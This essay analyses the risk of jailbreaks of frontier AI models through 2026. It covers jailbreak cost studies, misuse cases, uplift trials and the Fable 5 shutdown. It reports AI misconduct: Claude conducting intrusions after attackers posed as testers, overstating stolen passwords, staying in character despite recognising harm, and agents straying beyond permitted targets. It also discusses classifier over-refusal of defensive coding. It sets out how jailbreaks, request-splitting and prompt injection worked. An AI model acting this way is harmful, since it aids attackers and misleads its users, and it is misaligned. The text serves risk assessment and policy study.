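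Gray Swan also runs public contests. In the one that ended on November 27, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to jailbreak 26 models and succeeded 2.8 percent of the time. Success rates by model ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at all, but they did so 157,308 times in total, an average of 133 times each.

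### Who can pay

Almost anyone could afford $58, a criminal gang could afford $14,000, and both amounts are trivial to a state. But FAR.AI's estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which took specialists time to build. Someone starting from nothing would need more time and skill. The dollar figures are also more reliable for ranking models than as prices.

These cost estimates can also be too high for an expert. Seven hours of work at, say, $200 an hour comes to $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound for the two strongest models it tested. The two measurements involve different models and methods, so they don't show that Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost $1,400 to jailbreak. But $14,000 is the cost of one rather unintelligent search method, and an expert might find a cheaper one. Few terrorists or fraudsters could hire that expert, however.

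For now, the second step in the case for holding back a system holds for skilled, patient attackers, because UK AISI has kept finding ways past the safeguards of the best-defended models. The step looks much weaker for amateurs working alone against those same models, unless someone gives them a working jailbreak. Attackers can also choose between models. If Grok 4.5 can give them the help they need, it doesn't matter to them that Fable 5 costs over 200 times as much to break.

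Besides spending money, an attacker who makes thousands of attempts may lose accounts, attract an investigation or reveal the project. A figure based on the price of using the model leaves out these risks, which may be the main deterrent for some attackers.

### How long a bypass lasts

A jailbreak's value to an attacker depends on how soon the developer notices and fixes it. If a $14,000 jailbreak works for a week, the attacker pays $2,000 a day. If it works for a year, the cost falls to $38 a day. A developer that can't make jailbreaks harder to find may still be able to make them less worthwhile by fixing them quickly.

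Fixing one jailbreak may do little to prevent the next. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's published safety information on GPT-5.6, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones that UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. A developer in this position needs to know how much longer it takes to find a new jailbreak after each repair, because if it still takes only a few hours, the repairs aren't making the system much harder to break.

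### Whether the testers tried hard enough

GPT-5.6 also shows how much a result depends on the tester. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, while UK AISI had found them in every round. The results are compatible because FAR.AI tried fixed combinations of mostly known techniques on the released product, while UK AISI's specialists could invent new ones during the tests before launch. Someone who saw only the leaderboard could easily have concluded that GPT-5.6 had no universal jailbreaks left to find.

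Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts also doesn't rule out that many exist. At 95 percent confidence, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent. That would mean 300,000 universal jailbreaks in a set of 100 million combinations, all made from techniques that Timm and colleagues already had. Their sample wasn't perfectly random, so this is only a rough guide, but it explains why they give a lower bound on the cost for the two strongest models instead of calling those models unbreakable.

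Grading errors can also hide successes. Timm and colleagues checked their automatic graders against human reviewers and found that the graders missed 23.6 percent of real jailbreaks. At that rate, a combination that works on 95 percent of requests would score about 73 percent, just below the 75 percent needed to count as universal. The totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. There is less reason to suspect an undercount for Claude and GPT, because human reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in 200 randomly chosen responses from earlier versions. Neither the graders nor the reviewers tested whether the harmful answers were correct.

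A developer can make its safeguards look stronger by hiring weak testers, giving them little time or asking them to repeat old attacks, and outsiders have few ways to tell. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, to compare them between models, or to decide how much stronger they should be for a more capable model. Until there is one, anyone who claims that nobody has broken a model should report the testers' skill, hours, budget and access, whether they could adapt their attacks to the model's replies, and when they tested it. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the attacks failed only because the test was weak.

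## How much harm follows when manipulation succeeds?

A $58 jailbreak is a poor reason to hold back a model if the attacker can't do much harm with the answers. The case for restraint starts from the premise that someone could use a manipulated model to do grave harm. People have already manipulated models into helping with espionage, extortion and weapons design, so this premise no longer rests on speculation alone. But the documented harm is mostly stolen data, and experiments have had mixed results on how much models would help someone who wanted to kill many people.

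### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping its extent. The roughly thirty targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. After the attackers persuaded Claude that they were defensive testers, it searched the targets' networks, found weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins, including some at major technology companies and government agencies.

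The attackers got a lot of work out of Claude with little effort. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in through it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and analysing a database, with five to twenty minutes of work from a person.

Claude also made mistakes. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

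These details come from Anthropic alone. It named no victims and published no technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other defenders could search for in their records. Security researchers criticised this at the time because they could not check the account. The estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work covers only the tactical work. People chose the targets and built the software that directed Claude. The attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, so Claude seems to have supplied labour more than new techniques. A state-sponsored group might have broken into some of the same organisations with human hackers, though more slowly.

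### What attackers did in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of them show the range:

| Who | What they used Claude for | Known result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group linked to Russian state espionage | Phishing, break-ins, and rebuilding malware whenever security software detected it | Took mail from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
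| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Searching apps and code for exposed passwords, then copying company data | Took over a terabyte from one technology provider, and data on about 200 customers of another company |
| One French-speaking political hacktivist | Finding flaws, breaking into websites and building a tool to expose opponents | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
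| Weapons group in northern Yemen | Writing guidance software for rockets and missiles | Test-fired one guided rocket, apparently without success |
| Chinese dating-app studio | Running more than 4,700 fake personas | Deceived at least 25,000 people in two weeks |

The hacktivist's case is the clearest sign of change since 2025. The espionage group was well resourced and built its own software for directing Claude. The hacktivist worked alone, used attack software that anyone can download, and ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, which are passwords that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense.

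Anthropic notes that none of the cyber operations depended on an entirely new technique, although the hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. The attacks mainly became cheaper and faster. More AI autonomy did not always mean more damage, and a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

Some attackers needed more manipulation than others. The weapons group hid its purpose and split the work across many sessions, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but refused less consistently when the developer divided the work into small pieces. The dating-app studio barely had to hide anything, because its instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app. In a few conversations,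 including some where users disclosed a serious illness, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

Anthropic described five biology cases involving working scientists, whom it does not accuse of intending harm. One researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers kept this work on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that those models gave mostly clerical help. In another case, if Claude would refuse a request, a platform serving virologists sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic's safeguards worked there too, but they may only have moved the work to another company's model.

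Anthropic chose these cases as its most notable, so they are not a sample of typical misuse. It also can see little of what happens after material leaves its platform, or of what people do with open-weight models they run privately. But this time it published many technical traces, and Microsoft had independently described the Russian group's attack on hotel Wi-Fi in July.

Only one of the cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This may be because those models have stricter safeguards. However, Fable 5 was unavailable for part of the period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

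Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3 percent of them used AI to build attack tools such as malware. Anthropic concluded that high-risk attackers differ from low-risk ones in how well they orchestrate AI systems, and no longer in technical skill. A jailbreak that keeps working on an agent for days is therefore much more worrying than one that produces a single forbidden answer.

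### Losses from hijacked agents

In demonstrations, researchers have used prompt injection to make AI agents upload private files and turn on a boiler. In 2026, criminals used the same method on real victims.

Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that had stolen data from hotel-booking companies and demanded payment. The group placed malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which exposed its credentials, including API keys from several model providers. The group used the stolen keys to continue its attacks, and tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. Other criminals used prompt injection to steal keys from services that give customers access to AI models.

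Anthropic does not estimate these losses. The owner of a stolen key pays for the thief's computing, and the thief's activity appears under the owner's name. In a separate theft, ShinyHunters affiliates used one company's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The documented victims of agent hijacking are therefore mainly AI businesses and their customers. Similar attacks on ordinary people's email assistants may be rare, or they may not have been traced.

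### What uplift trials have found in biology

To measure uplift, researchers give some people a model and others only the internet, set everyone the same task and compare the results. Ideally they assign people at random, so that neither group starts out more skilled. They can report the result as a ratio or a difference, but the expected harm depends on the difference. A model that raises the chance of success from 5 to 10 percent doubles it, and so does one that raises it from 0.01 to 0.02 percent, but the first adds one success in every 20 attempts and the second adds one in every 10,000.

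The largest public trial in a real laboratory found that AI models gave novices little help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with access to models without safety classifiers (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 percent). More of the people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 percent), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

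Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is good evidence against a very large effect for novices using mid-2025 models, but a modest effect remains possible.

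Models helped much more when the work stayed on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, and 89.6 percent reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study was small, with ten people doing the written tests and 47 doing longer tasks that required programming. Models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models.

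The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two results and suggests uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. It also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed the benefit, but they could check this only on the task of growing cells.

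*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) had 527 non-experts plan an attack, which neither earlier experiment did. The participants used either an unreleased model or ordinary internet search, and experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least a tenth of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote new plans with the model and when they used it to revise old ones.

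Only the plans for radiological attacks met this test. The experts rated 69 percent of the model-assisted chemical plans and 19 percent of the biological ones as containing expert-level instruction, but neither subject showed material uplift. An alarming answer alone is therefore weak evidence of uplift, because people may get nearly as far with a search engine. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, report that the model no longer met the test after further safety training and better filters.

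### What uplift trials have found in cybersecurity

The evidence on cybersecurity changed within months. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial that RAND, a US research organisation, ran for UK AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants generally struggled even with AI, which did not improve their performance by a statistically significant amount. But in June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues concluded in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that AI available by April had made hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. They compared agents with humans instead of repeating the trial, so their result is more direct evidence of what agents can do than of what a novice would achieve with one.

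People still contribute to AI-assisted attacks, at least with cheaper models. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 people into 20 pairs by their experience of penetration testing, which is attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. In each pair, one randomly chosen person could use an agent running on an open-weight DeepSeek model. During eight hours of testing, people with the agent found more real weaknesses and reached more machines. When the agent worked alone, it failed to get into any internal machine. The person with the highest individual score worked without AI. People with the agent also went outside the permitted targets much more often, so having a person in charge did not keep the agent within its limits.

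*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on 1,078 teams in a hacking competition, 120 of which used agents. Experienced teams gained a lot, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. The agents were not assigned at random, so the teams may have differed in other ways. Still, an agent could bring basic attacks within a novice's reach and help an expert even more.

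### Why volunteers are a poor substitute for attackers

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes recruiting a truly representative group for such a study as "probably impossible". Real attackers may work for years, recruit specialists or receive state funding. They also have to buy materials and avoid the police, which volunteers don't. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory, and Gupta and colleagues had to rely on experts' guesses about whether a plan would work because nobody could ethically try it. The trials could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much AI would help real attackers.

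Averages can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose a model is useless to 99 people in 100 but lets the remaining one build a weapon. A trial that gives the model to 77 people has only a 54 percent chance of including anyone it would help, and a single extra success would look like chance.

### What a jailbreak adds

The marginal risk of a jailbreak is the harm people could do with it beyond what they could do with the best alternative. Suppose an attacker has a 2 percent chance of success with search engines and ordinary hacking tools, 5 percent with an open-weight model, and 6 percent with a jailbroken commercial model. The jailbreak adds one percentage point. If a better open-weight model then raises the alternative to 5.8 percent, the jailbreak adds only 0.2 points, although an attacker without it is more dangerous than before. A company can therefore be right that its model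 adds little danger while the total danger grows. The dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak was partly about how much risk the jailbreak added.

Most uplift trials compare people using AI with people working without it, so they don't measure the marginal risk of a jailbreak. An attacker who can't jailbreak a commercial model can download an open-weight one, and Yu and colleagues showed that such a model already helps skilled hackers. The trials may therefore overstate what a jailbreak adds, even if they measure the total effect of AI correctly.

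Refusal rates don't measure the marginal risk of open-weight models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the company's open-weight model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests on average. But anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals, so Beam's marginal risk depends on what it could then do that existing open-weight models can't.

Small increases also add up. If each of ten releases makes attackers 5 percent more likely to succeed than the previous one, the total increase is 63 percent. A regulator that compares each model only with its predecessor could approve all ten.

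Attackers' choice of model is also some evidence of marginal risk. The virologists' platform regained access to Claude within days of a ban, even though it could already send requests to other models. Its users evidently thought Claude offered something the others didn't. Stolen keys are weaker evidence of such a preference, because they also save the thief money and help hide the thief's identity.

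### How the answer changes as models improve

UK AISI estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months. At that rate, tasks become almost six times as long in a year, rather than about 2.8 times. The RAND trial's weak result was therefore out of date soon after the trial ended.

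In biology, the change is harder to measure. Anthropic was confident that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it can no longer give that assurance for its current models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites work showing that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recreating a live virus from synthetic DNA. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of novices using late-2026 models that is as large as Hong and colleagues' trial, so the best evidence about physical work concerns models well over a year old.

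### Why the absence of a catastrophe proves little

None of these documented cases of manipulation caused mass deaths. Four years have passed since ChatGPT made language models widely available, which may seem like a reassuring record, but it's a short time in which to observe a rare event. If disasters happened at random once every ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in four years would be

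e^(−4/10) ≈ 0.67

or about 67 percent. At 95 percent confidence, four years without a disaster rule out only rates above about three every four years. Even this assumes a constant rate, whereas the models of 2022 could do far less than those of 2026. If only the last year is relevant, a risk of one disaster per decade would have left no trace about 90 percent of the time.

Developers and governments can use actual cases to judge the risk of theft and espionage, and those cases already show serious harm. For mass-casualty attacks, they have to rely on capability tests, uplift trials and judgments about who might attempt one, because by the time there was a documented case, people would have died.

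## The shutdown of Claude Fable 5: which jailbreak should stop a model, and who decides

In June 2026 US officials had to judge how much harm a jailbreak could do before anyone had documented an attack that used it. On a Thursday evening they heard that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and by late Friday Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide use.

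### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9, and gave Mythos 5 to selected partners the same day. Officials had reason to take the underlying model seriously. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that Mythos could find several software flaws and chain them into an attack by itself, and that it was the first model to complete both test ranges UK AISI uses to measure hacking ability. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and met no objection.

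On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had jailbroken the new model. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's opinion of the model.

The two sides describe Friday, June 12, differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said officials called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. By both accounts, Anthropic had not done so when a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users lost access at about 10 p.m.

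Lutnick's letter, quoted in News Times (2026), required a licence before Anthropic gave either model to any "foreign person", wherever located. It did not mention American users. But under the "deemed export" rule in US law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, according to the law firm Steptoe. Anthropic would have needed to know every user's nationality, which it could not reliably check in real time. The rule also covered the company's own foreign employees, so Anthropic shut off access for everyone, including Americans.

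The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26 Lutnick allowed approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, after deciding that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What the Amazon researchers found

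Most of what outsiders know about the Amazon report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, a security expert and the founder of Luta Security. Anthropic showed her the report, and she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Moussouris described the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security problems but fixed the code when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses. Moussouris did not consider this a bypass. Defenders find and fix flaws and test the repairs every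 day, and she called this work "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security".

Anthropic also reported that in one case Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. In its published list of what Fable 5's classifiers should stop, Anthropic classes fixing simple or already identified flaws as "benign use" and exploit development as "high-risk dual use", which it means to block. By these rules, most of what the researchers obtained was harmless, but the exploit code looks like something the classifiers should have caught. Anthropic called the finding overall a borderline case.

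Anthropic's main defence was that the safeguard's failure had given attackers nothing useful. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models that it asked to reproduce the demonstration could do so, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and older models.

### The government's case and Anthropic's

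David Sacks, who advises the White House on technology, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons on June 13. He said a partner both sides trusted had found a way through the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities, and Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. He also thought it odd for a company that had lobbied to have Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon to dismiss a bypass as minor.

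Responding to the point about weaker models, an official told Axios that the administration did not regard them as national security threats because they did not reach the level set by Mythos. On this view, GPT-5.5's ability to find the same simple flaws hardly matters, because the worry is what else someone might get out of Fable 5 by the same method. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, agreed with the administration and called the models' potential reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning".

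Semafor reported a further suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It added that it had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, UK AISI and others, none of whom had found a universal jailbreak. About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter against the directive. They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the government was taking the best tools away from defenders.

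The published evidence favors Anthropic's account of what the researchers obtained, but it doesn't answer the question the official raised. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws. Such a test can show that a request gets past the refusal, but not whether the same request would expose flaws in other software that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models has the same limit because it covered the flaws in the report. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. That may well be true, but the results it has described would be the same if it weren't. Trying the technique on code with flaws that the weaker models are known to miss would test the claim.

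Officials also issued the order without making the full case for holding a system back. Amazon had evidence that someone could easily get past a safeguard, but to justify a shutdown, officials also needed reason to think that grave harm could follow and that no lesser measure would do. A lesser measure turned out to exist, because Anthropic built a new classifier while the model was offline. Officials can answer that they asked for a repair first. The disputed hours on Friday therefore matter, but no public record establishes what Anthropic knew when it declined.

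The history between the two sides made the dispute harder to resolve. Earlier in the year the administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms that would let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks such restrictions are sometimes warranted, wondered in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* whether the motive was "objective national security concerns or something else". An official complained to Axios that Anthropic had shown the report to an expert the administration viewed as a "radical Democrat". The expert's politics would have mattered much less if there had been a published test for serious jailbreaks.

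### What Washington asked for

According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It imposed a licence requirement and named no technical fix that would end it. Sacks made the clearest public demand, which was that the reported bypass be fixed or the model withdrawn. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited three commitments by Anthropic, according to DW's account of a letter seen by Reuters. The company would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

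No official in these statements asked for a model that nobody could jailbreak, but Anthropic argued that the order implied something close to it. Anthropic said that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading companies, because every safeguard in the industry has some narrow way around it.

Several researchers agree that nobody could meet such a standard. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, considers every model vulnerable in principle because none can learn from examples exactly where to refuse. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, which extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI guardrails and concludes that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Reddie's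 *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) warns that a regime that assumes perfect control may be incompatible with having useful frontier models.

These arguments work against a demand to prevent every jailbreak, but they are weak against Sacks, who asked for only one repair. A company that cannot prevent all jailbreaks may still be able to block a particular one within days. Moussouris made a stronger objection to the single repair, arguing that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" because the requests were defensive and blocking them would make the model worse at defence.

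### What the repair cost

Anthropic's new classifier is a test case for her claim. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases Fable 5 may give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both "extraordinarily strong".

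If CAISI did think the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, the case for the shutdown looks weaker, since Fable 5 had those safeguards when Commerce acted. But this is Anthropic's summary of a government body's opinion, published while the company was trying to restore confidence in its product. The 99 percent figure also covers only one technique and doesn't show how the classifier handles reworded versions, which attackers would presumably try first.

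The change also led to more refusals of harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admitted this when it announced the change but gave no figure, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the change was worthwhile. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris called the result "friendly fire". She argued that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they have to use a weaker model when the classifier flags their defensive work, while attackers keep using open-weight and foreign models. She also expects other US companies to make their safeguards oversensitive so that the government won't single them out.

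If Moussouris meant that Anthropic could not block the behaviour, she was wrong, but she was apparently right about what blocking it would do. The gain in security is hard to see because, if Anthropic's comparison is correct, an attacker stopped by the new classifier can get the same help from Opus 4.8, which now receives the request from Fable 5.

### A scale for judging jailbreaks

After the shutdown Anthropic proposed a way to rate jailbreaks so that companies and governments would have common terms for the next dispute. It drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and calls it an early draft. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

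| Axis | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models give the attacker the same help | Output at the level of an expert, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many kinds of target and attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
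| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Reviewers add the scores and convert the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may not lower the level, but they may raise it, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon or if combining it with another weakness makes it more dangerous.

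The scores are added unless capability gain is zero, in which case scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. This fits the formula for yearly harm, in which zero uplift means zero added harm. Adding the scores also fits the formula if each extra point stands for a multiple of the risk, because adding points then amounts to multiplying risks.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw before any other tool could. Capability gain would have been high. If the technique worked only on that flaw, breadth would have been zero, lowering the total. But reviewers could still have raised the level, because the draft lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software as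 a reason to do so. If someone got the same result from a jailbroken model today, capability gain would be zero, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell, and the scoring would end there.

The Amazon finding also scores CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, because reviewers would stop at the first axis. Without that rule, discoverability would be high because the researchers made an ordinary request that any programmer might make. Ease of weaponization would probably be fairly high too, even allowing for the manual steps. If the same request let people find flaws that only Mythos-class models can find, the rating would rise from the bottom of the scale to somewhere near the top.

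So almost everything depends on one measurement, and a company can influence it. Reviewers have to choose which flaws to test and which other models to compare. They also need access to the unrestricted model to know what a jailbreak might release. At present, only the developer and the testers that it or the government admits have that access. Anthropic wrote the draft in the weeks after a shutdown that would probably have counted as unjustified under the draft. That is a good reason for someone else to do the scoring, though not a reason to think the axes are wrong.

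The scale also measures only marginal risk, so a jailbreak's rating can fall while the total danger grows. Marginal risk suits a decision about withdrawing one model, but a government worried about total danger would need a different measure.

CNAS had published a rival proposal on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. Its axes are universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the released content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain the technique). The main difference is depth, which distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one exchange from one that keeps working throughout an agent's long task. Anthropic has no separate axis for this and should probably add one, given how much of the real misuse in 2026 involved agents working for hours or days. CNAS would also put the government in charge. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would reproduce each reported attack, try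 it on other companies' models and match the response to the severity. Responses would range from a patch to identity checks on users to cutting off public access.

Resilient Cyber compares AI companies maintaining a scale to software vendors scoring their own flaws, and would prefer an independent body to do it. It favours OWASP, a software security non-profit whose own scale for AI weaknesses has reached version 0.8. That scale covers poisoning and misbehaving agents as well as jailbreaks. The scale's founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as from NIST and the NSA, and the essay's writer is one of them. The essay also points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous on an agent with access to a company's live systems than on a customer-service chatbot, and Anthropic's four axes don't account for this.

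### Who can stop a model now

Neither scale has legal force. Four existing arrangements are relevant to whether a government can stop a model, and their tests differ widely.

| Arrangement | What it tests | Who judges, and on what evidence | Can it stop a model? | How a company can object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US export law | Risk to national security from foreign access | The Commerce Department, which can act by private letter | Yes, worldwide and within hours | Apply for a licence, negotiate or go to court |
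| Executive order of June 2, 2026 | Whether a model's hacking ability passes a classified threshold | The director of the NSA, using classified benchmarks | No | The order creates no rights that a court could enforce |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Whether the company has adequate controls | The company's own staff, auditors and board | No | There is no order to appeal |
| EU AI Act | Breaches of the act, and serious risks to the EU | The European Commission, which can demand documents and test the model | Yes, in the EU | Normally a hearing first, then the EU courts |

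Commerce relied on two powers in June. One lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Neither power refers to jailbreaks, so Commerce did not have to show that the jailbreak met any particular measure of seriousness.

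Lawyers doubt that these powers extend as far as Commerce used them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. Using the military-intelligence rule to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide was also unprecedented. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

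In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations, the factual basis for the military-intelligence finding and the criteria for lifting the order. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem. S&P Global (2026) reports that at a July hearing Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said no rule required them to.

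Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that Lutnick reserved the right in the June 30 letter to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

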